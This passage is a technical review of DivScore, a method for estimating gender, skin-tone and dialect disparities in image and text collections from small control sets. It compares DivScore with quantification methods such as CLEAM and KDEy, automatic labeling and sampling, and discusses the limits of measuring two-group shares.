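
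The estimate was good for "almost all" tags but poor for some, and an auditor without labels would not know which. The random-sample estimate also had low error on CelebA, but it required new labels for each tag. The paper's baselines do not include a gender classifier, although automatic gender labels were accurate on celebrity photographs in the same researchers' earlier study.

For text, Keswani and Celis used TwitterAAE, a dataset of about 60 million posts, to estimate the shares of African-American English and White English. They built collections of 1,000 posts with dialect shares from 0 to 100 percent, took control sets of 50 from an auxiliary set of 200, and repeated this 25 times. On average, the scores followed the true disparity with both random and chosen examples, and those based on chosen examples had smaller errors in most cases. As with the portraits, each collection and its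 control set came from the same pool, which guaranteed that the examples were relevant to the collection's domain.

The labels make this test even easier. They come from a language model, not from the writers themselves. The model estimated the probability that each post came from a given demographic group, and Keswani and Celis kept only posts with a probability of at least 0.99 for one of the two dialects. This left about 100,000 posts in African-American English and 1.06 million in White English, some 2 percent of the dataset. The test therefore shows that DivScore can reproduce another model's labels on the clearest posts. A search for an ordinary topic would return mostly posts that the filter removed, and a control set of very clear examples might not separate them well by dialect.

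### Who gets chosen

Algorithm 2 is designed to select people who look typical of their own group and unlike the other. A woman with short hair and a dark suit is likely to have a low γ(x), so she is less likely to enter the control set than a woman who fits the stereotype. Keswani and Celis warn about this problem, giving the example of a control set for gender that has a high gap because it leaves out transgender people. The penalty on near-duplicates offers limited protection because it favors pictures that differ from the earlier picks in any respect, including background color.

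The collection still includes people whom the control set leaves out, and DivScore counts each of them partly toward one group and partly toward the other, according to whom they resemble. None of the tests can show how much this matters, because all of them use two groups. Buolamwini and Gebru assigned the portraits' gender labels from names, titles and appearance, and they say that such labels do not address transgender identities.

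Keswani and Celis recommend revising automatically chosen control sets by hand. They also recommend that any agency using a control set publish it and ask the affected communities for comments. Publication seems clearly right, since 50 pictures are few enough for anyone to inspect. But adding less typical women and men by hand will usually narrow the gap, and a narrow gap made random examples unreliable for skin tone. Keswani and Celis do not discuss this drawback or test a hand-revised set, so how much reliability would be lost is unknown.

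In the dissertation, Keswani also suggests that users could define their own control sets to express their idea of diversity. Two users might then get different disparities for the same collection. That may be acceptable for someone choosing a varied set of pictures, but an auditor who wants to hold a company to a disparity figure needs one that others can reproduce.

*Human Centric Visual Diversity Auditing*, from Sony's AI research group, avoids categories altogether. It uses 638,180 human judgments of which faces look alike to learn continuous dimensions along which faces vary. These dimensions can be used to compare how varied two datasets are, but they do not give the share of each group, so they cannot replace an estimate of disparity. The study also found that annotators' demographics influenced which features they weighed most when judging similarity, so human judgments of resemblance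 are not a neutral standard either.

The choice of α affects both which examples enter the control set and how biased the score is. Keswani and Celis used 1 for the portraits and 0.1 for the Twitter posts, do not state a value for CelebA, and say that it is unclear how to find the best one for a new kind of material. The question was still open in the dissertation two years later. An auditor could split the auxiliary set, choose examples from one half with several values of α, build collections with known shares from the other half, and keep the value that gives the smallest error on those collections.

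## An independent test and other ways to estimate group shares

The method's inventors ran all the tests described so far. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested the method, which they call "Diversity", on new collections. They wanted to know how evenly image generators produce women and men, so they used faces from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, two generators trained on the celebrity portraits in CelebA-HQ. Crowd workers labeled about 9,000 faces from each generator by gender and by whether the hair was black, and these labels supplied the true shares. The control set was a random, balanced selection of real portraits from CelebA-HQ.

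### Four underestimates

Women made up 0.642 of the StyleGAN2 faces. DivScore estimated their share at 0.550. Counting a VGG-16 classifier's predictions gave 0.532, and CLEAM, the corrected count that Teo and colleagues propose, gave 0.636. A share of f corresponds to a disparity of 2f − 1, so the true disparity was 0.284 and DivScore's estimate was 0.10. The table gives all four cases as disparities, with the larger group as group 0.

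| Collection | True | DivScore | VGG-16 count | CLEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, gender | 0.284 | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.272 |
| StyleGAN2, black hair | 0.286 | 0.164 | 0.206 | 0.280 |
| StyleSwin, gender | 0.312 | 0.124 | 0.110 | 0.336 |
| StyleSwin, black hair | 0.336 | 0.216 | 0.250 | 0.354 |

DivScore identified the larger group every time but reported only 35 to 64 percent of the true disparity. Its first estimate missed nearly two thirds of the disparity, yet the error looks small, at 14 percent, because Teo and colleagues express errors as a percentage of the larger group's share. The errors are unlikely to be due to chance, because all four go in the same direction and none of the 95 percent confidence intervals contains the true share.

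These results also come from a strengthened version of DivScore. When Teo and colleagues used the standard VGG-16 on real photographs, DivScore worked well for gender but badly for black hair, especially in very unequal collections. They trained the network further on CelebA for each attribute, which helped. DivScore still performed poorly for two harder attributes, "young" and "attractive", and they left it out of those comparisons. CLEAM's average error on the same attributes was below 1 percent of the share. The extra training also requires a large labeled dataset, which removes much of the reason for using DivScore.

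### Why the estimates moved toward balance

Teo and colleagues attribute the errors of both DivScore and the plain count to ignoring the classifier's mistakes. This explanation is doubtful because DivScore never assigns anyone to a group, and its rescaling serves the same purpose as CLEAM's correction.

CLEAM starts from the share p of faces that a classifier assigns to group 0. It also needs two rates from labeled examples: a, the fraction of group 1 that the classifier wrongly assigns to group 0, and b, the fraction of group 0 that it assigns correctly. If group 0's true share is f, then p should equal f·b + (1 − f)·a, which gives

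f = (p − a) / (b − a)

For the StyleGAN2 women, a more accurate classifier called ResNet-18 gave p = 0.610, with a = 0.017 and b = 0.947. The corrected share is 0.593 / 0.930 = 0.638, close to the true 0.642. (For VGG-16, the published rates give 0.626 instead of the reported 0.636, a discrepancy too small to affect the comparison.)

DivScore's formula for s₀ has the same form, with average similarity in place of the classifier's count. Both methods take a lower and an upper value from labeled examples and fail if these values are wrong for the collection.

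That suggests another possible cause, a mismatch between the real faces in the control set and the generated faces in the collection. If the feature vectors of generated women and men differ less than those of real women and men, DivScore will shrink every disparity. To turn 0.284 into 0.10, the difference for generated faces would have to be about 35 percent of the difference for real ones. Teo and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, and their other results are mixed evidence for it.

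On collections of real CelebA photographs with gender disparities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, DivScore gave 0.90, 0.57, 0.42, 0.18 and −0.04. As the hypothesis predicts, these estimates are not consistently closer to balance than the true values. For black hair, however, the estimates were 0.61, 0.40, 0.32, 0.22 and 0.04, so DivScore underestimated the larger disparities even though every face was real. The classifiers were also about as accurate on generated faces as on real ones. VGG-16 correctly classified 80 percent of real women and 82 percent of generated women. This makes a large loss of distinctiveness less likely but does not rule it out, because classification accuracy depends only on which side of a boundary a face falls, whereas DivScore depends on how far the face is from the boundary.

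The additional training could also have caused some of the error. A network usually separates the pictures it was trained on more sharply than new ones. CelebA-HQ consists of enhanced CelebA photographs, so the training may have included some of the control portraits. If so, the gap inside the control set would be too wide and the scores too small. Repeating the test with a control set of hand-labeled generated faces would show how much of the error comes from the real portraits.

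In 2023, auditors already had a simpler option in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. It can classify a face by comparing it with "a photo of a female" and "a photo of a male", without any training for the task. Its uncorrected estimate of the group share for StyleGAN2 was 0.653, a disparity of 0.306. The error was about 0.02, compared with 0.18 for DivScore.

### How many labels each method needs

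If the two groups have equal shares, a random sample of 50 gives a disparity with a standard error of 2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14, so about two thirds of such samples give a disparity within 0.14 of the true value. Sampling all 29 of the CelebA collections that Keswani and Celis audited would take 1,450 labels, while their auxiliary set took 500. At these sizes, DivScore with chosen examples needs fewer labels than sampling when there are more than ten collections. With random examples, it needs fewer from the second collection on, since the control set takes only 50 labels, plus a few extra to find 25 people from each group.

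In the four cases with generated faces, DivScore's error was between 0.12 and 0.19, which is about the typical error of a random sample of 40 or so pictures. An auditor can reduce the sample's error by labeling more pictures and can state its margin of error. More labels would not remove a systematic error from DivScore.

Sampling is also more accurate for image search than the figure of 0.14 suggests. When a search returns 100 pictures, labeling 50 of them brings the standard error down to 0.10, because only the other 50 remain uncertain. If the auditor wants only the average disparity over 29 large collections, 17 labels from each are enough, or 493 in total. The standard error is then about 0.24 for each collection but only 0.045 for the average. DivScore's reduction in labeling matters most when the auditor needs a separate figure for each of many collections.

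### Quantification

The research field of estimating class shares in unlabeled data is called quantification. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain why counting a classifier's predictions usually gives a poor estimate. A fairly accurate classifier can still make more mistakes in one direction than in the other. In their example, a classifier assigns 40 of 100 job candidates to a minority group when only 30 belong to it.

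The simplest correction, Adjusted Classify and Count, dates from 2005 and uses the same formula as CLEAM's estimate of the share. It relies on label shift, the assumption behind DivScore's domain relevance. Teo and colleagues report that another label-shift method, BBSE, did worse than CLEAM, estimating the share of women in StyleGAN2's images at 0.621 against CLEAM's 0.638. But for two groups, the standard version of BBSE solves the same equation as CLEAM, so the difference probably comes from how Teo and colleagues implemented BBSE.

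DivScore is itself a quantification method that describes a collection by its average similarity to examples. Other methods use more information. For instance, KDEy takes a classifier's probability for every item, models how these probabilities are distributed within each labeled group, and finds the mixture of groups that best reproduces the distribution in the collection.

Jaenich and colleagues point out that in search, most retrieved items are related to the query, while most labeled items are not. Members of a group may therefore look different in the results than in the labeled data, which would violate the shared assumption. To address this, they run the same query on a labeled pool and calculate the correction from the labeled items it retrieves.

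They tested this on English Wikipedia articles with 97 queries and a pool of 10,000 labeled articles. They measured the error in a fairness score, which compares the mix of groups near the top of the results with the mix among all relevant articles. For gender, KDEy's average error was 0.037, against 0.068 for plain counting. For geographic location, the errors were 0.132 and 0.212. A simpler correction did worse than plain counting on location, at 0.298, possibly because it had too few labeled articles per query. An auditor therefore cannot assume that any correction is better than none. The test used text rather than images, and its labeled pool was 20 times the size of the auxiliary set for CelebA.

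### Automatic labels and human checks

The 2021 objection that a new classifier needs a large labeled dataset is much weaker now that models can produce the training labels. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labeled almost 200 million pictures of people in a public collection that developers use to train image models. Three multimodal models, which process both pictures and text, first labeled a sample. The researchers then trained a smaller classifier, mainly on cases where all three models agreed, and used it to label everyone.

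The gender classifier was 97.2 percent accurate on test pictures labeled in the same way, and 95 and 90 percent accurate on two datasets from other researchers. Two annotators also checked 648 pictures. The classifier never confused women with men in these pictures, but sometimes assigned a gender where the annotators chose "unclear" or "mixed". For race and ethnicity, its agreement with the annotators was 0.638, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.654, which limits how accurate any estimate of racial and ethnic shares can be.

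Even small error rates affect a count. If a classifier has the same accuracy A for both groups, the disparity it measures is, on average, the true disparity multiplied by 2A − 1. The CEO disparity of −0.78 would be measured as −0.73 at 97 percent accuracy and as −0.62 at 90 percent.

General-purpose multimodal models can also do the labeling directly. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the name, description, profile picture and three posts of each of 263 X users. It got gender right for 98 percent of them, race or ethnicity for 85 percent and age group for 58 percent. The researchers had excluded ambiguous profiles, so accuracy on ordinary users would probably be lower. However, GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

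Human labels can help an auditor allow for such errors. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, use 100 to 1,000 human labels to audit face datasets. Their gender classifier was 97 percent accurate on CelebA and 94 percent on generated faces, but their skin-type classifier reached only 76 percent on generated faces and no more than 65 percent on CelebA. To test whether a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, they replace a random fraction of the automatic labels, equal to the classifier's error rate, with coin flips. This makes false alarms rarer but real imbalances harder to detect, and the procedure doesn't estimate each group's share.

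A standard technique from survey statistics is more useful to an auditor who wants a share. A model labels the whole collection, people label a random sample of it, and the auditor corrects the model's total by its average error in the sample. Suppose the disparity from the model's labels is −0.70, and its only mistakes in 50 checked pictures were labeling three women as men. Each mistake moves the sample's disparity by 2/50, so the correction is +0.12 and the estimate becomes −0.58.

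With 50 human labels and a model that is wrong 3 percent of the time, the standard error is roughly 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the human labels alone. If the model is wrong 10 percent of the time, the standard error is 0.09. The technique does not require domain relevance, because the checked pictures come from the collection itself. But it needs new human labels for every collection, although fewer than plain sampling would need for the same accuracy.

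### A browser plugin for image search

Keswani and Celis suggest building DivScore into a browser plugin that audits the gender diversity of Google Image results. The user would not have to label anything, and the plugin could report a disparity without assigning a gender to any individual.

A control set may not suit every query, because dress, setting and pose vary with the query. Suppose a few men in the control set wear helmets and none of the women do. Every picture of a construction worker, woman or man, may then be somewhat more similar to the men's examples. If the average similarity to the men rises by 0.07 and the gap is 0.35, the men's estimated share rises by 0.07 / 0.35 = 0.2. A page with equal numbers of women and men would get a disparity of −0.2.

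This kind of error would be especially misleading because it follows occupational stereotypes. Helmets would push the plugin's estimate for construction workers toward men, and uniforms would push its estimate for nurses toward women if only the women in the control set wear them. The plugin would then report stereotyped results even for a search engine that returned equal numbers of women and men for both queries. The CelebA test does not show how large the effect would be, since its collections differ in features such as eyeglasses but all show celebrities. An auditor could measure the effect by labeling the results for a few dozen varied queries and checking whether the errors follow the stereotypes.

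Jaenich and colleagues' remedy would fit this problem, but it needs labeled pictures for each query, or a labeled pool large enough to contain some for most queries. That loses the main advantage of using one small control set. A plugin based on a current classifier seems more promising, because a good classifier depends less on clothing than general-purpose similarity does. It would still make some mistakes because of clothing. Girrbach and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

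Either plugin would also need to find the people in the pictures first. Girrbach and colleagues used a separate detector, which was completely correct on 82.5 percent of 200 checked pictures. They discarded people who occupied fewer than 30 pixels in either direction, because gender labels became unreliable below that size.

### What a two-group share leaves out

Measuring the disparity between women and men leaves out non-binary people, and better classifiers do not solve this. Girrbach and colleagues label a picture "unclear" when it lacks visible cues, so the label does not indicate the person's identity. All these image methods estimate perceived gender, which may not match a person's identity.

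For more than two groups, Keswani and Celis suggest measuring the gap as the largest share minus the smallest. By this measure, a collection with 49.5 percent women, 49.5 percent men and 1 percent non-binary people would have a gap of 0.485, even if these were exactly the shares in the population. When some groups are small, an auditor needs to compare each group's share with a chosen target instead. A target of 1 percent also requires far more precision than DivScore has achieved in any test.

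Dividing the six Fitzpatrick skin types into lighter and darker halves loses information in a similar way, because a collection whose darker-skinned people are all type IV gets the same disparity as one where they are all type VI.

Shares also do not show how pictures portray people. Kay and colleagues found sexualized pictures of women in the results for some occupations, including construction worker. Adding more such pictures to a mostly male page would bring its disparity closer to 0, so the audit would record an improvement. Keswani and Celis leave measuring such portrayals to future work.

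An auditor can detect some harmful associations by changing which pictures are in the collection. In LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues selected pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. The share of men was 57 percent higher in these pictures than in the whole dataset, the share of people perceived as Black was 51 percent higher, and the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206 percent higher. DivScore could in principle estimate disparities for such a collection if the control set suited pictures of arrests and courtrooms. But the auditor has to know which words to look for, and a demeaning picture may have a neutral caption.
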